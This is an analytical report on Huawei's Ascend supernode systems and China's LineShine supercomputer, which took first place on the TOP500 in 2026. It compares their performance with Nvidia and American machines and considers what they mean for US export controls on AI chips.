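Huawei lacks access to the most advanced chip manufacturing, so it competes by joining more chips together. In March 2025 it launched a system with 384 Ascend 910C chips and a speed of up to 300 petaflop/s, which its cloud business rents out as CloudMatrix 384. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu 2025), a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu, does not specify the number format for that speed, but it is almost certainly FP16, since Xu presented FP8 as a new feature of the next generation of chips.

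| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| FP16 peak (petaflop/s) | 300 | 180 |
| FP16 peak per chip (petaflop/s) | 0.78 | 2.5 |

Huawei's system had 1.7 times the speed of Nvidia's rack but used 5.3 times as many chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that it also had about twice the memory bandwidth and drew 3.9 times the power, or 2.3 times as much per operation.

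The comparison was useful to Nvidia, which wanted permission to sell in China. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told Bloomberg Television that Huawei's chip was probably comparable to the H200 and that CloudMatrix scaled up to a larger system than Nvidia's latest. When President Trump decided in December to allow H200 sales, Bloomberg reported that officials had judged CloudMatrix to perform as well as the Nvidia rack.

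That judgement was reasonable for a buyer choosing between the two systems. It was weaker evidence for export policy, because China was short of chips and the comparison did not show how many systems it could build. Jeffrey Kessler had put Huawei's limit for 2025 at 200,000 Ascend chips. That many would fill about 520 CloudMatrix systems, with a combined FP16 peak of 156 exaflop/s, less than that of Colossus alone.

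In September 2025, Xu said Huawei had installed over 300 systems. A year later the company put the number at more than 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A thousand would have a combined FP16 peak of 300 exaflop/s, equal to that of about 300,000 H100s.

### The Atlas 950, announced and delivered

In the September 2025 speech Xu also announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the fourth quarter of 2026, with 8,192 newer chips and a speed of 8 exaflop/s in FP8 or 16 in FP4. He said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as the NVL144, a rack Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026, and 6.7 times the computing power. Each Huawei chip would therefore do about 12 per cent as much as each Nvidia chip. Huawei's system would fill 160 cabinets and 1,000 square metres, and seven Nvidia racks could match its computing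 power.

Seven separate racks would not be quite equivalent, though, because chips inside one Huawei system exchange data over a single fast network. This helps with models that send each token to experts on many chips, as DeepSeek's do. According to the IT168 article *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), Nvidia's electrical links become unreliable beyond about a metre, which keeps its units to one rack, while Huawei uses optical links between cabinets. The article also concedes that Chinese chips may be eight to ten years behind Nvidia's on some measures.

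Xu's most ambitious claim was about a cluster of 64 of these systems, with more than 520,000 chips and 524 exaflop/s in FP8. He said it would be "unequivocally" the most powerful in the world, with 2.5 times as many processors as Colossus and 1.3 times the computing power. Both ratios fit a Colossus of about 200,000 H100s, so Xu was comparing a machine planned for late 2026 with one that existed in 2025. By November 2026 xAI had the much larger Colossus 2, which was far ahead of Huawei's site at Horinger.

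The systems Huawei delivered were also smaller than the ones it had announced. It first showed the Atlas 950 in public in July 2026, at a Shanghai conference that Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, called China's flagship AI gathering. The machine had 1,024 chips and did 1 exaflop/s in FP8, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (李 (2026), in *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*). It was an eighth of the announced size, and its speed was slightly below the 1.2 exaflop/s that Xu's ratio implies for the Nvidia rack. IT168 still gave 8,192 chips as the maximum in August, but in November 快科技's *撑起万亿大模型！华为昇腾950超节点获全球顶级大奖* (2026) gave 1,024 as the full configuration.

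The next system was also smaller than planned. Xu had promised an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips and 30 exaflop/s in FP8 for late 2027. In September 2026 Huawei presented one with 4,096 chips and 8 exaflop/s, though it now expected the first of the chips earlier, in the first quarter of 2027. The headline of *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) still mentioned 15,488-chip clusters and a speed of 120 "EFLOPS", with no number format.

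Shilov reported that Huawei had postponed selling the chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home. Foreign customers could rent them instead. A cluster for these customers, built from the Ascend 950DT for about $150 million, began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that the wider cloud service opened to foreign customers on 30 November.

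Chinese media mostly repeated the system-level claims. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) quoted Xu as saying that the Atlas systems were the most powerful of their kind and would remain so "for years to come". In November 2026 快科技 celebrated a prize for the Ascend 950 system at a conference in Wuzhen and reported that it used 45 per cent of its peak computing power, 1.8 times the industry average. That would be nearly double what DeepSeek got from its H800s, but Huawei has an interest in a high figure and the article omits which model produced it.

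Xu was more candid about the hardware than much of this coverage. He told Yicai that a single Ascend chip still lagged behind Nvidia's and that Huawei's confidence came from its clusters (Yicai Global, *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*).

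## 2026: China returns to first place

On 23 June 2026 a Chinese supercomputer took first place on the TOP500, a position American and Japanese machines had held since 2018. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflop/s on LINPACK, about a fifth more than El Capitan. It used Chinese-designed processors and no separate AI accelerators. The US had put the centre on its Entity List in April 2021, so American companies could not sell chips to the centre without a licence that officials would normally refuse. LineShine kept first place in November.

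### The machine and its LINPACK run

Work on the hardware began in 2023, according to Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, which the list's co-editor published on the day of the announcement. The chief designer was Lu Yutong, who directs the national supercomputing centres in Shenzhen and Guangzhou. The machine has 22,680 nodes, each with two processors of a new type, the LX2. Its peak speed follows from the processor's specifications:

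- Each LX2 has 304 cores, which each do 128 FP64 operations per cycle at 1.55 billion cycles a second. 304 × 128 × 1.55 billion is about 60.3 teraflop/s.
- The 45,360 processors together have a peak of 2,736 petaflop/s. The LINPACK run reached 80 per cent of that.

A core can do 128 operations per cycle because it contains a matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers with a single instruction. Most of the fastest machines have such circuits in their accelerators. The press called LineShine "CPU-only" because its designers put them inside the main processor. *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), from Sun Yat-sen University, where Lu is a professor, calls this "Online Acceleration" and argues that it avoids the overhead of copying data between processors and accelerators.

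Outsiders can check the LINPACK run, because TOP500 gives the size of the problem, n = 37,647,359:

- Operations: (2/3)n³ is about 3.56 × 10^22 FLOP, which takes 4.5 hours at 2.198 exaflop/s.
- Memory: n² numbers at 8 bytes each come to 11.3 petabytes, or 500 gigabytes for each node.

A node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory beside its processors and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so most of the matrix had to stay in ordinary memory while the processors fetched blocks of it. LINPACK loses little speed from this arrangement because it uses each block many times. Nobody has published the same details for OceanLight or Tianhe-3, the Chinese exascale machines that never appeared on the list.

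Earlier reports had given different speeds for LineShine. In May, Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54 exaflops LineShine supercomputer* put it in the 1.54-exaflop/s class and reported 20,480 processors. That figure was the number of nodes in an earlier configuration, which had twice as many processors and a peak of about 2.5 exaflop/s. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* gave a target of 2 exaflop/s.

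### Who designed and made the LX2

The Shenzhen centre has not disclosed the chip's designer, manufacturer or manufacturing process. Jon Peddie Research, a chip-industry analyst firm, attributes the design to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors.

Scientists' papers offer some support for this. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) lists Huawei's BiSheng compiler and Hyper MPI, a program for passing messages between nodes, among the software used on LineShine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) lists Huawei's mathematics library, KML. But software written for one company's Arm processors can run on another's, and the LINPACK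 run used open-source packages. Huawei is the most likely designer, though nobody has confirmed it.

There is even less evidence about which factory made the chip. Tom's Hardware names the 7-nanometre-class process of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, as the obvious candidate, because China cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits and Taiwan's TSMC cannot serve such a customer. But Huawei had earlier obtained TSMC-made silicon through intermediaries, so this reasoning does not rule out TSMC. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC'26*, reports that each group of 40 cores on the LX2 has two switched off. Chip makers often do this, on any process, to salvage chips with small flaws, so it does not identify the factory.

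A similar question applies to the chip's high-bandwidth memory. Each LX2 carries eight small stacks of it, so the whole machine needed about 363,000 stacks. The United States restricted sales of such memory to China in December 2024, while the machine was in development. Dongarra's report does not identify the supplier. If the stacks came from abroad, LineShine is less independent than its publicity suggests.

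TechSpot (2026) also qualifies the "made-in-China" label because the LX2 uses Armv9, a set of basic processor instructions designed by the British company Arm. Chinese engineers still had to design the circuits that carry out those instructions, and TechSpot describes the processors, network and storage as domestic developments.

### LineShine and China on each measure

China's standing in 2026 depends heavily on the measure:

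| Measure | China | United States | China's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine on LINPACK (petaflop/s) | 2,198 | 1,809 | 1st |
| Fastest machine on HPCG (petaflop/s) | 22.00 | 17.41 | 1st |
| Fastest machine on HPL-MxP, June (exaflop/s) | 7.92 | 16.7 | 4th |
| FP16 peak of the same two machines (exaflop/s) | 10.9 | 43 | – |
| LINPACK speed per watt of the same two machines (gigaflop/s) | 52.1 | 60.9 | – |
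| Machines in the top ten | 1 | 4 | Joint 3rd |
| Systems on the list, November | 18 | 163 | 7th |

The American figures in the first five rows are all El Capitan's. On HPL-MxP, which allows low-precision arithmetic, Aurora and Frontier also beat LineShine. TOP500 lists LineShine fourth at 7.9227 exaflop/s, just ahead of the German machine JUPITER at 7.9221, although JUPITER has less than half of LineShine's LINPACK speed.

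LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during its LINPACK run, 42 per cent more than El Capitan, and was 22 per cent faster. It was less energy-efficient than El Capitan but much more efficient than Aurora, which does about 26 gigaflop/s per watt.

### Was it built only for the ranking?

TaihuLight, the previous Chinese leader, had given critics a good reason to distrust a high LINPACK speed, since it came only third on the more memory-dependent HPCG in 2016. LineShine does not fit that pattern. It was 1.22 times as fast as El Capitan on LINPACK and 1.26 times as fast on HPCG, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). These are the HPCG scores as a share of each machine's peak:

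| Machine | Country | HPCG (petaflop/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 22.00 | 0.80% |
| El Capitan | United States | 17.41 | 0.62% |
| Fugaku | Japan | 16.00 | 2.98% |
| Frontier | United States | 14.05 | 0.68% |
| Aurora | United States | 5.61 | 0.28% |

Part of the improvement over TaihuLight comes from the LX2's memory, which can deliver one byte for every 15 operations the chip can do, compared with one for every 22 on TaihuLight. HPCG's main step needs four bytes per operation, so memory would limit LineShine to about 45 petaflop/s. LineShine reached almost half of that limit, while TaihuLight reached about a third of its own.

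LineShine's HPCG score is unexceptional for a machine of its size. Fugaku, a Japanese machine that entered the list in 2020, has a fifth of LineShine's LINPACK speed but 73 per cent of its HPCG score.

The HPCG score may also overstate LineShine's performance on the largest problems. To reach it, each processor had to read about 1.9 terabytes a second, far more than its ordinary memory can supply, so the test data almost certainly came from the 64 gigabytes of fast memory in each node. El Capitan has 512 gigabytes per node, all of it fast. A simulation that needs more than 64 gigabytes on each LineShine node will slow down unless its programmers manage the transfers between fast and ordinary memory well.

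Dongarra writes that LineShine "is not just intended for the Linpack benchmark", and his main evidence is the research done on it. Researchers submitted 14 entries based on LineShine for the 2026 Gordon Bell awards. Three became finalists for the main prize and three for the climate prize. One group screened ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Another ran a global climate model with one-kilometre grid spacing that simulated about one year of the whole Earth system per day.

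Dongarra took many of these results from the project's own account, so the outside judges' choice of finalists is stronger evidence. Swayne (2026) reports in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that a Chinese team then won the main prize for work at exascale. The prize alone would not show that LineShine is useful, because Chinese scientists have other exascale machines.

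*CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulation of the human brain's network of neurons, and Dongarra gives its size as 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The simulation ran at 24.4 petaflop/s on 18,432 LineShine nodes, or 1.1 per cent of their peak. That is close to LineShine's share of peak on HPCG and far below its 80 per cent on LINPACK. For programs of this kind, the HPCG table was a much better guide to performance than the TOP500 ranking.

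### How strong is it for AI?

The experts cited in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) thought the result was stronger evidence of Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its position in AI. Reuters also accurately reported that LineShine contained no advanced AI chips, though its LX2 processor is closer to an AI chip than the word "CPU" suggests. The LX2 does 241 trillion FP16 operations a second, compared with 148 trillion for Nvidia's H20 and 312 trillion for the older A100. Its fast memory has the same bandwidth as the H20's.

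The LX2 would score even higher under US export rules. Dongarra lists each node at 1,920 trillion operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers, or 960 trillion per processor. Each processor's total processing performance would therefore be 7,680, about half the H100's score and well above the licence threshold of 4,800.

The whole machine is modest by the standards of AI companies. Its FP16 peak of 10.9 exaflop/s equals that of about 11,000 H100s. This is five times the peak of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 but about an eighteenth of that of xAI's Colossus in early 2025. Reuters' experts were therefore right that first place on the TOP500 did not mean China had the fastest computer for AI.

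Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at a University of California institute, told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems. At the same LINPACK speed per chip as Microsoft's Eagle, a cluster would need about 56,000 H100s to beat LineShine. For Goodrich's claim to hold, at least five companies or sites would need a cluster that large.

Colossus, with about 200,000 chips, would almost certainly qualify. The other clusters probably exist too. By Epoch AI's estimates, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 56,000 would be about 2 per cent of an average company's stock. But LINPACK needs all the chips to work on one problem, and some of those chips do little or no FP64 arithmetic. The chips in Nvidia's GB300 rack are so slow in FP64 that a cluster would need about 1.6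 million of them to match LineShine's speed on paper. Goodrich's claim is likely to be right for clusters of 2023–2025 chips, although nobody has run the test. It will become less true as companies replace those chips with newer ones.

### Did the export controls fail?

Jon Peddie Research concluded that LineShine "proves export controls didn't stop China's HPC [high-performance computing] ambitions". That is hard to dispute for this machine. The Shenzhen centre had faced a presumption of denial since 2021, began building the hardware in 2023, and ended up with the fastest machine on the list.

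But the controls since 2022 were aimed mainly at AI, and one machine is weak evidence of whether they worked, because China can lead the TOP500 and still be badly short of AI chips. LineShine needed about 91,000 processor dies, two for each LX2. Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies for its AI chips in 2026, so a supercomputer of LineShine's size takes only a small part of one year's production. LineShine also uses unusually little high-bandwidth memory, about as much as 18,000 H100s, and memory was the main limit on China's AI chip output in 2026.

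Goodrich told Reuters that China hoped observers would overlook such details and decide that the controls were useless. He may be right about the motive, but he offered no evidence.

LineShine's lack of accelerators does not by itself show that the US controls worked. Reuters said the machine probably lacked advanced AI chips because the tools to make them were still under US controls, and Tom's Hardware had linked China's CPU-only machines to a shortage of GPUs. Lu's team gave an engineering reason. Another Chinese machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, has eight GPU-type accelerators in each of its 5,632 nodes, about 45,000 in all, according to the paper on interatomic potentials. China could therefore build an exascale machine with accelerators, so scarcity was probably not the only reason Shenzhen built one without them.

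### Why China submitted this machine

Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputer market research firm Intersect360 Research, told Reuters he was surprised that China had submitted the machine and wanted recognition, but not that it was first. Chinese centres had kept their fastest systems off the list for years, most likely for fear of more American sanctions.

Tom's Hardware suggests two reasons for the change. The project reportedly had no public funding, which made disclosure less politically sensitive, and Washington had no Western parts to cut off. The centre was also already on the Entity List, so it had less to lose. These reasons do not fully explain the timing, because the centre in Wuxi has been under sanctions for just as long and also uses Chinese processors, but still has not submitted OceanLight.

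Chinese state media treated the result as proof of national strength. After the November list, *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026), in People's Daily, said the second win underscored "the leading edge of Chinese supercomputing". Ma (2026) made the same case in the Global Times article *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, emphasising the first places on LINPACK and HPCG. LineShine did rank first on both, and the HPCG result makes the Chinese case stronger than it was in 2016. But the headline omits the third test the TOP500 reports, on which three American machines were ahead.

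*Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, was more complete. It reported that China had only 18 systems on the list and ranked seventh, while the United States had 163.

LineShine was the first Chinese machine to lead the list in nine years, but Cozma mistakenly called it the first Chinese submission in that time. China had hundreds of systems on the list in between. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) was more precise. It described the top five as the only "publicly verified" exascale computers, which allows for the Chinese machines that never appeared on the list.

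### Little response from Washington

In 2010 President Obama cited China's fastest supercomputer in a speech within weeks of its taking first place, and in 2016 TaihuLight prompted a two-day meeting of American intelligence and energy officials. By early December 2026, neither the administration nor Congress appeared to have publicly mentioned LineShine by name, though officials may have assessed it privately. President Trump signed an order on quantum computing that aimed to keep the United States ahead of China, but he did so the day before the June list came out.

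On 16 November, the day the next list came out, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American AI chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race". His statement did not mention supercomputers.

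Days later the committee found that the US government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China in six months, as CNA reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed firms. If most were as fast as the H200, their combined FP16 speed would be about 80 times LineShine's, although deliveries have lagged far behind approvals. American officials worried mainly about AI had good reason to pay more attention to these sales than to an FP64 ranking. They also had few obvious ways to act against LineShine, since its owner was already under sanctions.

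### The list with the fewest new machines

TOP500 (2026) reported that the November edition had 27 new systems, the fewest in the list's history "by a wide margin", and that the top ten had not changed since June. The edition a year earlier had 45 new systems, according to The Next Platform. Their combined peak was 1.48 exaflop/s, just over half of LineShine's.

In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Shilov (2026) links the record low number of new entries to AI data centres, which were taking much of the new hardware. That is plausible, since AI companies rarely submit their machines and the list increasingly misses the fastest-growing kind of computing. But the number does not show how much of the fall came from supercomputing centres buying fewer machines and how much from owners choosing not to submit them.

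The combined speed of all 500 systems rose from 14.99 to 18.74 exaflop/s between November 2025 and June 2026, and LineShine accounted for nearly three fifths of the increase.

The number of Chinese systems on the list fell while China held first place, continuing the decline that began after its withdrawal. *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) listed 30 Chinese systems, which put China fourth behind the United States, Japan and Germany. By November it had 18. Only 27 new systems entered the November list, so at least 12 of the 27 they replaced were Chinese. TOP500 noted that no other big system from China was reported in November. The accelerator-based exascale machine in the April paper was among those missing.
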